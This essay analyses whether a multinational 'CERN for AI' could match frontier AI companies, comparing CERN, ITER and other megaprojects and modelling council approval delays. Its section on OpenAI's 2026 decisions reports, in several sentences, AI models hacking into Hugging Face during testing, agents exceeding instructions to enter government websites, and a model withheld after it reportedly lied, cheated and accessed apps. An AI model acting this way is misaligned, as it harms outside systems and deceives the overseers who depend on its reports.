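# Could a Multinational AI Lab Keep Pace with Frontier AI? Evidence from International Megaprojects

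## Joint AI projects and the international organisations they are compared with

A joint AI project is a body that several governments own or direct together and that trains advanced AI models or does research on them. Researchers, think tanks and politicians have proposed many such bodies since 2023. Most proposals are modelled on an older international organisation. The usual choice is CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, but some use ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, or Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The governments would share the cost of advanced AI and some of the control over it, which a few companies now hold. Even supporters worry about speed. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which favours a joint project, lists bureaucracy among the drawbacks,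 along with the resulting risk of falling behind competitors.

Private developers together release new frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their time, several times a year. Each new generation requires a training run, a continuous computation that lasts weeks or months. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that only a few companies could carry out such runs at the frontier, and only once or twice a year. The ITER Council, where the governments behind the reactor vote, meets at least twice a year, according to ITER's *Governance*. It held its thirty-seventh meeting in November 2025, eighteen years after the founding treaty took effect. If a joint AI project's council met that often and had to consent at two or three points in the making of each model, the project could spend a year waiting for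 meetings. A joint project doesn't have to work that way, but the best-known precedents handle their largest decisions like this.

### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

The label "CERN for AI" covers at least four different kinds of institution. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, catalogued 14 proposals and three existing projects that use the label, and found a joint lab for building frontier models, an international institute for testing safety, a way of securing computing power for Europe, and a publicly funded counterweight to commercial labs. This summary comes second-hand from a reply to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a forum post opposing the idea, and the commenter drafted the reply with an AI model, so the exact counts may be off. The four categories fit the published proposals well.

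The most ambitious proposals are for joint labs that would build frontier models. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single, heavily guarded facility that would be the only place in the world where models could lawfully be trained with more than a set amount of computing power. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do.) Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international public-private partnership that would develop leading systems and spread access to them, especially in societies the market serves badly. Forethought, a research group, proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", in which a US-led coalition of democracies would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the development. Its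 *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) sets out the historical case for the plan. Belfield proposes a US-led partnership in which allied governments and companies would together pay for computing clusters too expensive for almost any single firm.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage wants companies and countries to merge their frontier efforts into one civilian project. It would work first on secure chips and data centres, then on safety, and only then on making the models much more capable. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* describes plans under way in Europe for a non-profit lab that is meant to be among the world's best.

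A safety research lab would have a narrower job. Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models to work on reducing the risks. Chatham House, the British policy institute, argues that a lab that does not build the most capable systems depends on companies for access to them, and that companies have commercial reasons to limit that access. Findings would reach the lab late, and good researchers might prefer to work where the newest models are.

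The shared computing facility is the version the European Union has taken furthest. The EU runs a network of AI Factories, publicly funded computing centres for researchers and start-ups, and has called for bids to build up to seven much larger "gigafactories" with up to €10 billion of public money. Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, notes that the European Commission has compared its computing plans to CERN. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Holger Hoos and his colleague Morten Irgens dispute this comparison, arguing that distributed computing investments are no substitute for a single research centre with talent and long-term money behind it. By contrast, the Commission's chief scientific advisers had recommended a "distributed institute for AI", and their deputy chair, Nebojša Nakićenović,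 welcomed a Commission plan for an AI partnership as consistent with that recommendation, according to Research Professional News' *'Cern for AI' seen as a positive step* (2025).

Koukoulopoulos, a mathematician, argues for publicly funded frontier AI for academic research as a counterweight to the companies. Every researcher would get free basic access, and anyone who needs large amounts of computing could apply for it. Researchers put unpublished ideas into these systems and need to know that nobody will reuse them, and some of the strongest models are open only to people whom the companies employ or select. These reasons have little to do with building the best model first, but the public model would still have to be good enough that scientists would choose it, so the project would face much of the same problem as a frontier lab.

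Real plans combine these categories. *Building CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes a European institution that would do basic research on reliable AI, scale up what works, build applications and develop hardware, for €30–35 billion over the first three years. CFG wants it to be able to advance the frontier eventually, though not necessarily from the start. A public computing facility can be much smaller than those used by frontier labs. In early 2025 the EU capped computing investment in one AI Factory at €400 million, which CFG estimates would buy about 5,000 of the best Nvidia chips, while OpenAI and others were building clusters of more than 100,000.

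What "keeping pace" would mean depends on these differences. A computing facility has to buy new chips before its old ones fall too far behind, but it never has to release a model. A safety lab has to get access to other developers' models soon after they exist. Only a frontier lab has to repeatedly complete the whole model cycle, from deciding to build a new model to releasing it. MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would also ban frontier training elsewhere among their members. If the ban held, it would remove much of the competition that makes speed urgent.

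Brundage acknowledges that the label leaves many questions open: how many countries take part and which ones, whether the project is a government agency or something looser, who makes the big and small decisions, and whether it starts from scratch or builds on existing companies. Nearly all of these choices affect how fast the project can move.

### The parts of an intergovernmental project

Intergovernmental projects differ a good deal, but most have the same half-dozen parts.

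The founding agreement is the treaty, convention or charter that creates the organisation and sets its purpose, members and voting rights. Governments sign it, and then each usually has to ratify it by getting the approval its own law requires, often from a parliament. States can sometimes avoid a new treaty. For example, CFG recommends a joint undertaking, a type of EU body in which the Union and its partners fund research together under the existing EU treaties.

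Member states vote in a council, which makes certain "reserved decisions" itself and leaves the rest to a chief executive, usually called the Director-General. ITER's council reserves many decisions. It appoints the Director-General and senior staff, adopts the rules on staff and project resources, approves each annual budget, sets the project's total budget and decides whether to admit new members. Under the same rules, an AI lab would need a vote of its member governments to hire its head of research.

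Members contribute in cash or in kind. Contributions in kind are components, staff or computing time, which members generally supply by placing orders with their own industry. One member, the host state, provides the site and usually the connections to power and roads. It also grants the organisation legal privileges, such as immunity from the host state's courts. Chatham House thinks that this legal status, together with direct funding from several governments, makes CERN better protected from political pressure than any national laboratory. The organisation buys things under procurement rules, which generally require public bodies to invite competing bids and justify their choice. Members often expect their own companies to win contracts in some proportion to what they contributed.

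Suppose a joint AI project modelled on ITER wants a large new computing cluster for its next model. Its engineers work out how many chips and how much electricity they need, and where the building would go. The Director-General turns this into a proposal with a price. At ITER, one standing committee advises the council on science and technology and another on management and budgets, so a purchase this size would probably go through both. The proposal would then go to the member governments, because delegates rarely vote on large sums without instructions. For a cluster of advanced chips, the ministries of research and finance would want a say, and perhaps those responsible for trade and security too.

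The council votes on the engineers' proposal at its next meeting. If that is six months away, the proposal waits until then unless the members call a special session or agree in writing. If the purchase would exceed the total budget, each government also has to find more money, which may require its parliament's approval. Once the money is available, staff publish a call for tenders, wait for bids, score them and answer complaints from losing bidders before the Director-General signs the contract. If a member has promised the cluster as an in-kind contribution, its national agency buys it under national rules, and the people who will use it have less say over when it arrives.

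Only some of this time counts against the joint form, because a private company also has to specify the cluster, find the power and wait for the chips. Staff could shorten the process by inviting bids before the vote and making the contract conditional on it. A council can also let its director sign for anything within an approved plan, so a purchase like this might never come before the members. The relevant delay is the approval wait, the time in which the project stands still until someone with the power to decide has decided. It matters only where it falls on the critical path, the chain of steps in which any delay holds up everything after it.

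### CERN, ITER and the International Space Station

CERN was founded to help rebuild European science after the Second World War. Physicists including Niels Bohr lobbied governments for a common laboratory, and twelve states founded it in 1954 under UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency. It now has 25 members, all European except Israel. Its purpose is fundamental research, and it has mainly built and run particle accelerators that no member could afford alone. Each state sends two delegates to the council, one representing its government and one its scientists, but has a single vote. According to Chatham House, more than 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories worked on the largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, over about a decade. Its proposed successor would cost about $19 billion, and Feresin (2026) reports in *Can CERN’s $19bn effort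 to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* that the members have not yet agreed who will pay. The AI institution that the Centre for Future Generations proposes would need more than $19 billion in its first three years.

ITER has seven members, which together have about half the world's population: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States. They signed the founding treaty in 2006 to build a reactor that would test whether nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, can release far more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. The reactor is still under construction and will be the largest experimental fusion reactor in the world. Members make most of their contributions as parts rather than money, so the staff in France assemble components that factories on three continents make for different national agencies.

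The International Space Station is an orbiting research laboratory of a little over 400 tonnes. The space agencies of the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada built it under an agreement that fifteen governments signed in 1998. The first module was launched that year, and crews have lived aboard continuously since November 2000. Each partner owns what it contributed, and NASA, the American agency, leads the coordination, whereas the other two projects are each run by a single organisation with a council and a Director-General.

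### Drawing lessons from a few famous projects

It is hard to identify causes from only three cases. The projects differ in their voting rules, membership, starting decade and goals, and in whether members contribute cash or components. There are more differences than cases, so if CERN did well and ITER ran late, the record alone is not enough to determine which difference was responsible. Adding Intelsat, Airbus and a few others helps somewhat, but the sample is still small.

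The organisations usually compared with a joint AI project are not a fair sample. People cite CERN because it is a celebrated success and ITER because it is enormous. They seldom mention projects that governments discussed but never founded, or founded and quietly closed, although any estimate of the odds of success should include them. Authors also cite the same precedents for different reasons. Ho and colleagues name both CERN and ITER as models for one safety lab because both are scientific collaborations, while Hausenloy and colleagues cite them because each keeps a unique machine in one place. Neither group chose them for how quickly they made decisions. In a student project, *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, Darryl Wright warned that the analogy can leave people with a false sense that they know how to build such a body.

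The most serious problem with these comparisons is that the technologies differ. ITER's engineers are making a device that nobody has made before, and the Space Station's builders had to launch it in pieces. Both projects would have taken many years under any management. A computing cluster consists of thousands of nearly identical processors, and Chatham House expects that this modular design could let an AI institute grow much faster than earlier scientific megaprojects. So ITER's delays may be weak evidence about a joint AI lab. CERN's success may be weak evidence too, because a two-year delay makes an AI model obsolete but usually still leaves a new collider the most powerful in the world.

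Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, a year after its founding. But the American company that managed the system had ordered the satellite before the founding agreement existed, as Forethought points out. The launch is therefore weaker evidence that a multinational body can move quickly than the one-year gap suggests.

The causes of particular delays are more useful evidence than a project's total length. If records show that work stopped because a vote was pending, or because one member's component arrived late or did not fit another's, one can ask whether an AI lab would face the same problem. It also helps to compare organisations that use similar technology, such as a public body and a private company that bought similar computers, because the engineering is then roughly the same.

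## How fast frontier AI moves, and what waiting for approval costs

Whether a joint AI project can wait six months for a meeting without falling behind depends on how much its competitors advance in that time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released models regularly enough since mid-2025 that we can use their releases to estimate this.

### How often companies release new models

Each of the three companies brings out a new generation of models about once a year and updates it in between.

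| Developer | From one generation to the next | Time between them | Main updates in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 2025) to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 13 months | GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 12½ months | Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) to Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | 10½ months | Gemini 3.1 Pro, among others |

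With the updates included, OpenAI replaced its flagship every 67 days on average between August 2025 and November 2026. Anthropic's average from May 2025 to November 2026 was also 67 days. These averages leave out smaller, cheaper models and coding-only models. The gaps were uneven. GPT-5.2 came 29 days after GPT-5.1, while Opus 4.5 came 111 days after Opus 4.1.

The model cycle is longer than the interval between releases because a company works on several models at once. TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* gives the model's knowledge cutoff (the date of the newest material it learned from) as 18 May 2026. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, so at least the last part of the training and all the testing of the finished model took place within six months. OpenAI also launched GPT-6 Astra during that period. This is consistent with Belfield's estimate of one or two frontier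 runs a year.

### Computing power and money

The machines and budgets behind these models are growing even faster than the version numbers. In its report *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, calls growth in computing power the key to AI progress. According to summaries in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The summaries put the growth in spending at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic now spends roughly as much in a year as the European institution that CFG proposes would spend in its first three years.

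A fixed budget quickly falls behind growth like this. If a joint project starts out spending as much as a company whose spending triples each year, but its members have agreed to a constant yearly sum, by the third year it would be spending a ninth as much as the company. Growth this fast can't continue for long, but a project founded now would have to plan for at least a year or two of it.

Chips change quickly as well. Epoch AI found that shipments of the AI processors Broadcom makes for Google rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their combined computing power doubled. The average chip shipped was therefore about a fifth more powerful than three months earlier. Across the industry, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the largest single site, SpaceX's Colossus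 2 in Tennessee, so even a very large company with strong state backing can end up far behind.

### The decisions in one model cycle

A lab makes five main decisions when developing a new model. It sets a budget for computing and staff. It orders a cluster, choosing the type and number of chips and the site. It starts the training run, which commits the cluster to one model design and one dataset. During the run it may have to make changes, such as pausing, returning to an earlier checkpoint or adding safeguards. Finally, it decides whether to release the model, to whom and with what restrictions.

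The steps mostly have to happen in this order. A lab needs a budget before it can sign for a cluster, machines before it can start a run, and tests of the finished model before it can decide whether to release it. But one cluster can serve several models, so some cycles skip the second step. Only the changes during a run can't be scheduled in advance.

OpenAI made several of the later decisions publicly in 2026. In July, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking abilities. Early results also suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI announced its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. For the models closest to release, it had imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning,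 the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

At the same time, OpenAI adopted new monitoring meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, according to Liu (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the pause would delay later models but not the next one.

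That next model, GPT-6 Astra, came out on 3 September. OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests, and at first gave access only to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Later that month OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. On 28 September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October.

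Fifty days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026), OpenAI was still improving the model shortly before the launch and believes some early reviewers missed those last changes.

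Between mid-August and mid-November, OpenAI released one flagship model, stopped training again, withheld a second flagship and released a third. A council that meets every six months has an even chance of not meeting in a given three-month period.

This evidence is about the speed of the decisions, not their quality. The August pause came after OpenAI's models had attacked another company. Decisions about budgets and clusters also involve boards, lenders and suppliers, so a company probably makes them more slowly than it decides on a pause or a launch.

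Companies sometimes wait for governments too. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government barred the company from giving any foreign national access to the model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all customers and restored it on 1 July, less than three weeks after the ban began, once the Commerce Department had lifted it. A single government with a clear line of authority can evidently impose and remove a restriction within a month. This is harder for a joint project because several governments have to decide together, usually on dates they set long before.

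### Meetings, annual budgets and multi-year plans

ITER's council, which meets every six months, is the most cited example of a slow calendar. At its two-day meeting in November 2025, members heard reports on construction, manufacturing, assembly and licensing, according to ITER (2025). They noted that the project was slightly ahead of the schedule adopted in 2024, and that the critical path ran through the assembly of the reactor's large sector modules. Progress therefore depended on assembly work rather than on a council vote. Six-monthly meetings may do little harm where the main steps take years, but the steps in AI are much shorter, and waiting for the next meeting could easily delay them.

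Getting more money can take longer than waiting for the next council meeting, because a council like ITER's approves a budget only once a year. If staff find in February that they need more chips than the year's budget allows, they may have to wait until the next January, unless the council amends the budget or has left some room in it.

The European Union plans even further ahead, in seven-year budgets. Its governments agreed on the current one, for 2021 to 2027, in December 2020, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The EU has since moved money between programmes to fund AI, so the budget can be adjusted, but each move requires negotiation. Once the money is available, tendering adds a further delay, which can be measured for Europe's EuroHPC supercomputers.

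### Deriving the approval wait

A simple model gives a rough idea of what a calendar costs. Suppose the council meets every *m* months, and the project needs *n* approvals in a row, each of which it can request only after it has the one before. The first request becomes ready at a random moment between two meetings, so on average it waits half an interval, *m*/2. After the council approves it, the staff do whatever work leads to the second request. If this takes less than *m* months, the second request is ready before the next meeting and has to wait for it. The second approval therefore comes exactly *m* months after the first, and each later one takes another *m*. The average time from the first request to the last approval is

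*m*/2 + (*n* − 1)*m*.

If meetings are held every six months, getting three approvals takes an average of 15 months, with 3 months of waiting for the first and 6 for each of the other two. The total ranges only from 12 to 18 months, depending on when the first meeting falls. With monthly meetings, the average is two and a half months, provided the work between approvals takes less than a month.

Staff are working for part of that time. If the work between two approvals takes *w* months, the project spends *m*/2 + (*n* − 1)(*m* − *w*) months waiting for approval. With four weeks of work each time, a project with six-monthly meetings waits for about 13 of its 15 months, while one with monthly meetings waits for less than one month in total.

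Real steps are often longer. Suppose the cluster takes 4.5 months to deliver and build, training and testing take 3.5, and the council has to approve the cluster order, the start of the run and the release. A lab that could decide on the spot would need 8 months from order to release. Under a six-monthly council the project still needs 15, because both steps fit between meetings, but now only 7 of those months are idle. If the council meets monthly, the project waits after each step for the next meeting, so 4.5 months become 5 and 3.5 become 4. With half a month for the first request, the total is 9.5 months, of which 1.5 are idle.

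| Three approvals in a row | Meetings every six months | Monthly meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks of work between approvals | 15 months | 2½ months |
| The same, with papers due six weeks before each meeting | about 16 months | about 8 months |
| 4½ months to build the cluster, 3½ to train and test | 15 months (7 idle) | 9½ months (1½ idle) |
| One vote in advance covering all three steps | 3 months to the vote | ½ month to the vote |

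The second row shows how a deadline for documents can undo much of the gain from frequent meetings. If delegates need six weeks to read a proposal and get their instructions, a request ready four weeks after one monthly meeting misses the next two and goes to the third. Doubling the number of meetings without shortening the preparation would therefore save less time than expected.

The model assumes that the council decides at the first opportunity, but members can postpone an item or vote it down, and how often that happens depends on the voting threshold. The model also assumes that staff can do nothing useful while they wait, which is too pessimistic. They can prepare data or run small experiments, and a good manager would time the work to finish just before a meeting. With steps of five and a half months and meetings every six months, the project would lose only half a month per step.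 However, the length of each step would then have to fit the meeting schedule, and a run that missed a meeting by two weeks would delay the project by most of another half-year.

Written procedures let a council decide between meetings. The secretariat sends a proposal to the members, who vote by correspondence before a deadline. With a three-week deadline, three successive approvals take nine weeks. Members can also call extraordinary meetings outside the regular schedule, but the notice period and the time governments need to prepare set a minimum wait. Both methods suit urgent, well-defined questions better than disputed ones, since a government with doubts can ask to discuss the matter at the next full meeting.

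When meetings are rare, reducing *n* helps more than anything else. If the council approves the budget, the cluster and the general conditions for training and release in a single vote, the average wait falls from 15 months to three. After that, the director decides. The director practically has to decide on changes during a run, because a request that comes up at random would wait three months on average for a council that meets every six months, while OpenAI's whole August pause in training its models closest to release lasted two weeks. The members could let staff stop a run at any time and reserve only the right to restart it, but the machines would then sit idle until the members met.

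If the cluster has to go into a budget that the council adopts once a year, the first wait averages six months instead of three, and the three approvals take 18 months.

### What the lost months cost

In the cluster example, a council that meets every six months delays the project by seven months compared with a lab that can decide immediately. At its recent average pace, OpenAI releases three flagship models in that time.

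Open-weight models give a more telling comparison. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone can download and run them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its capability index, which combines many tests. On these figures, a joint lab that equalled the leading companies in every other respect could fall behind free models solely because it had to wait for council meetings. If the council met monthly, the wait would be a month and a half, and the lab would stay ahead of them.

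Open models may trail the frontier by more than those two estimates suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. If the larger figure still holds, a seven-month delay would leave the joint lab roughly level with open models. A delay of more than a year would more clearly put the lab behind them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

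A model released late also has to compete with lower prices. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost falls by about a quarter in a month and a half and more than fourfold in seven months. Estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found yearly declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. Even the lowest of these rates roughly halves the price in seven months.

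These are the costs of running a model, and they fall for the joint project too, so how much it loses depends on when it has to wait. If it waits before ordering its cluster, it can buy better chips once approval comes, and its researchers can adopt methods that others have published in the meantime. Waiting after the run has no such benefit, because the finished model only gets older. A wait between the delivery of the chips and the start of the run also wastes money directly. A project that spent as much on computing as Anthropic would pay more than $3 billion for every month its machines sat idle, although it could reduce the loss by giving them other work, as OpenAI did when it kept smaller runs going.

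A joint project could also overlap its cycles, as the companies do, by preparing a second model while the first waits for approval. It might then release a model every year, or even every six months, although each would take 15 months. But each model would still be seven months older at release because of the wait, and the project would need enough computing power and staff to run two or three cycles at once.

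## Whether a joint project has to match the private frontier

A lab that releases each model seven months late can't expect to have the best one. How much that matters depends on what its members want from it. Some supporters want a joint AI project to match the leading companies or overtake them. Others would ban companies from training frontier models, so the project would have no companies to keep up with. Others would settle for a good model some way behind the best. Some critics want governments to start with an inspectorate and build a joint lab later, if at all.

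### The case for matching the leading companies

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that a country without frontier models must either depend on American or Chinese systems or risk falling behind in productivity, science and defence. If it depends on them, the supplier can restrict the service, hold back the best capabilities or impose bad terms of trade. The paper proposes that mid-sized economies pool their computing power and researchers to reach the frontier, and then track or even surpass it. The talent exists, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Computing power is scarcer, with about 75% of the world's AI capacity in the United States and 5% in the EU. According to the paper, pooled capacity could produce frontier models within a few years,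 but keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment.

The US ban on foreign access to Fable 5 in June 2026 showed the risk of depending on US models, since no foreign government had a say in when the ban would end. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, recounts that the ban also covered Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced model, which the company had opened to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks earlier.

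Leicht (2026), normally a sceptic, made his case for a frontier project in *The Moonshot* within days of the ban. He argues that if the best models give their owners a decisive advantage and the United States can't be relied on to share them, a country needs its own frontier model at almost any price. He guesses that this would cost $500 billion over four years, including some 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. That is roughly ten times as much per year as CFG wants for its European institution.

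Leicht also thinks a lab that trails will struggle to hire and to make money. He argues that top researchers don't want to join what they see as a continuation of failed companies, and that there is no business case for being second best. He cites Elon Musk's xAI, which now rents computing power to Anthropic. The Chinese developer Z.ai is a partial counterexample. According to CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out but lagged behind the American frontier. Investors still raised Z.ai's value from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Its revenue for all of 2025 was $105 million, about 1% of the revenue Anthropic expected in the second quarter of 2026 alone. A trailing lab can evidently attract capital, at least while investors hope it will catch up, but a joint project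 would be unwise to count on sales.

Many people accept that the frontier matters but don't conclude that their governments should build frontier models. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026) summarises the views of more than 100 experts, who called non-frontier models an imperfect substitute for frontier ones. They advised improving conditions for private investment and securing access to foreign models, supplemented by selective public bets. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by an independent group of experts, treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial but focuses on foreign models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive.

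Government delays matter most under this view. A project that spent $500 billion and then lost seven months on every model would cost as much as a frontier lab but still be behind the frontier.

### A monopoly on frontier training

Both MAGIC and Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" would restrict competitors rather than try to outpace them. If no one else may train frontier models, the frontier advances only as fast as the joint project does.

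Under MAGIC, the lab's main task would be to build models as safely as possible, even if that took longer. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that it start with systems at the level of GPT-4, the best model when they wrote in 2023, and look for equally capable designs that are provably safe. Only then would it slowly make them more capable. If it couldn't prove a design safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

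William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's plan, wants the monopoly for "breathing space". He expects a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, and thinks that being able to pause then, even for a few months at a time, could be hugely valuable. But he also wants the project to pay for training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it gets far enough ahead to slow down at the crucial points.

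Neither organisation could enforce its own monopoly. MAGIC's member governments would check on one another, deny advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members, and order cloud companies to block any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the computing power that Belfield gives for GPT-4. Under MacAskill's proposal, the limit would be a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷, and members could exceed it with the project's approval if inspectors could verify that the new model couldn't automate much of AI research. Non-members that stayed below the limit would get cheap access to the project's models and a share of the profits, while countries that broke it would lose all AI-related trade.

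In practice, enforcement would fall to the United States, where most of the leading companies are, and to the few countries that make the chips. They would have strong leverage because, as Belfield points out, many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, fewer than make any of the sensitive goods on the nuclear export-control lists. But if new chips were withheld, developers could still use the ones they have, and better methods let them do more with the same computing power every year. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore keep lowering the limit, so inspectors would have to watch more and smaller data centres.

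If a capable country refuses to join, the project has to stay ahead of it. China, with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, is the obvious case. Estimates of how far its best open-weight model trails the American frontier range from three months (Raschka, December 2026) to eight (CAISI, in the spring). If American companies stopped on the day a treaty took effect while Chinese developers continued at their present speed, the project would have a lead of three to eight months. The seven-month approval wait worked out earlier would use up most or all of that lead before any pause for safety. The lead might last longer if Chinese developers have depended on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), because they would soon run out of stronger models to learn from.

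The ban could also arrive before the lab works. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this order, with national bans in the United States and a few other countries growing into a treaty that creates MAGIC. In the meantime, nobody in those countries could lawfully train a frontier model. People who want a long pause would welcome that, but outsiders would have time to catch up, and the companies and their customers would have more reason to lobby for repeal with each year that passed without new models. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside political feasibility.

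Belfield's sequence avoids the gap. Governments would first regulate frontier training at home, then create an international inspectorate, then allow chip exports only to countries that accept inspection. The joint lab would start as a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, and absorb the remaining private projects near the end. He thinks building these institutions may take years or decades. Until the last companies joined, though, the lab would compete with them for chips and researchers, so it would still need to keep a reasonable pace, even if it would eventually have a monopoly.

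### What an older model can still do

Before accepting that a joint project may trail the frontier, its members need to know what they would lose. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026 and judged it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. Comparing it with GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, gives a rough idea of how much capability an eight-month lag sacrifices.

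| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

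The older level of ability is nearly as good for well-defined questions with short answers, but far worse for hacking, unfamiliar puzzles and converting whole programs. Part of this pattern comes from the tests, since two models that both score close to 100% on a test can't be far apart on it. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are also private, and open models usually trail by more on private tests. Epoch AI estimates a shorter average lag of four months, but the gap it measured was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI and CAISI therefore differ more over the number of months than over the difference in quality.

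Scores may still understate how far a follower is behind the frontier. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) finds that closed models tend to be more robust and more generally useful than open models with similar scores, especially for people who regularly use them on new problems.

For longer lags we can use the time horizon, a measure developed by the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. More recent models have improved at closer to tenfold a year. Suppose the best model today has a horizon of 40 hours, one working week. Older models would then have roughly these horizons:

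| Age of the model | If horizons grow 3.3-fold a year | If they grow tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22 hours | 13 hours |
| 12 months | 12 hours | 4 hours |
| 24 months | 4 hours | 24 minutes |

The figures are rough. METR (2026) had measured human working times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its test and estimated the rest, and its upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate. The horizon also covers mainly software work, so it is weak evidence of how well a model drafts a letter.

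A six-month-old model could do most of what a ministry or a company needs, including programming jobs that take a person a day or more. It could also do considerable damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, which trails the frontier in hacking by six to seven months, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, at about $1,000 each. A cyber-defence agency with a six-month-old model would have no better tools than its attackers.

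A twelve-month lag hurts some tasks much more than others. The best score on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a service that guided people through repairs by camera would have been almost useless with a model from the start of that period. Drafting, translation and searching through files would suffer much less. A model 24 months behind is mainly good for short, routine jobs. But models don't wear out, so a tax office that built a system for sorting letters two years ago can keep using it, though without the improvements made since.

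### Following at a distance

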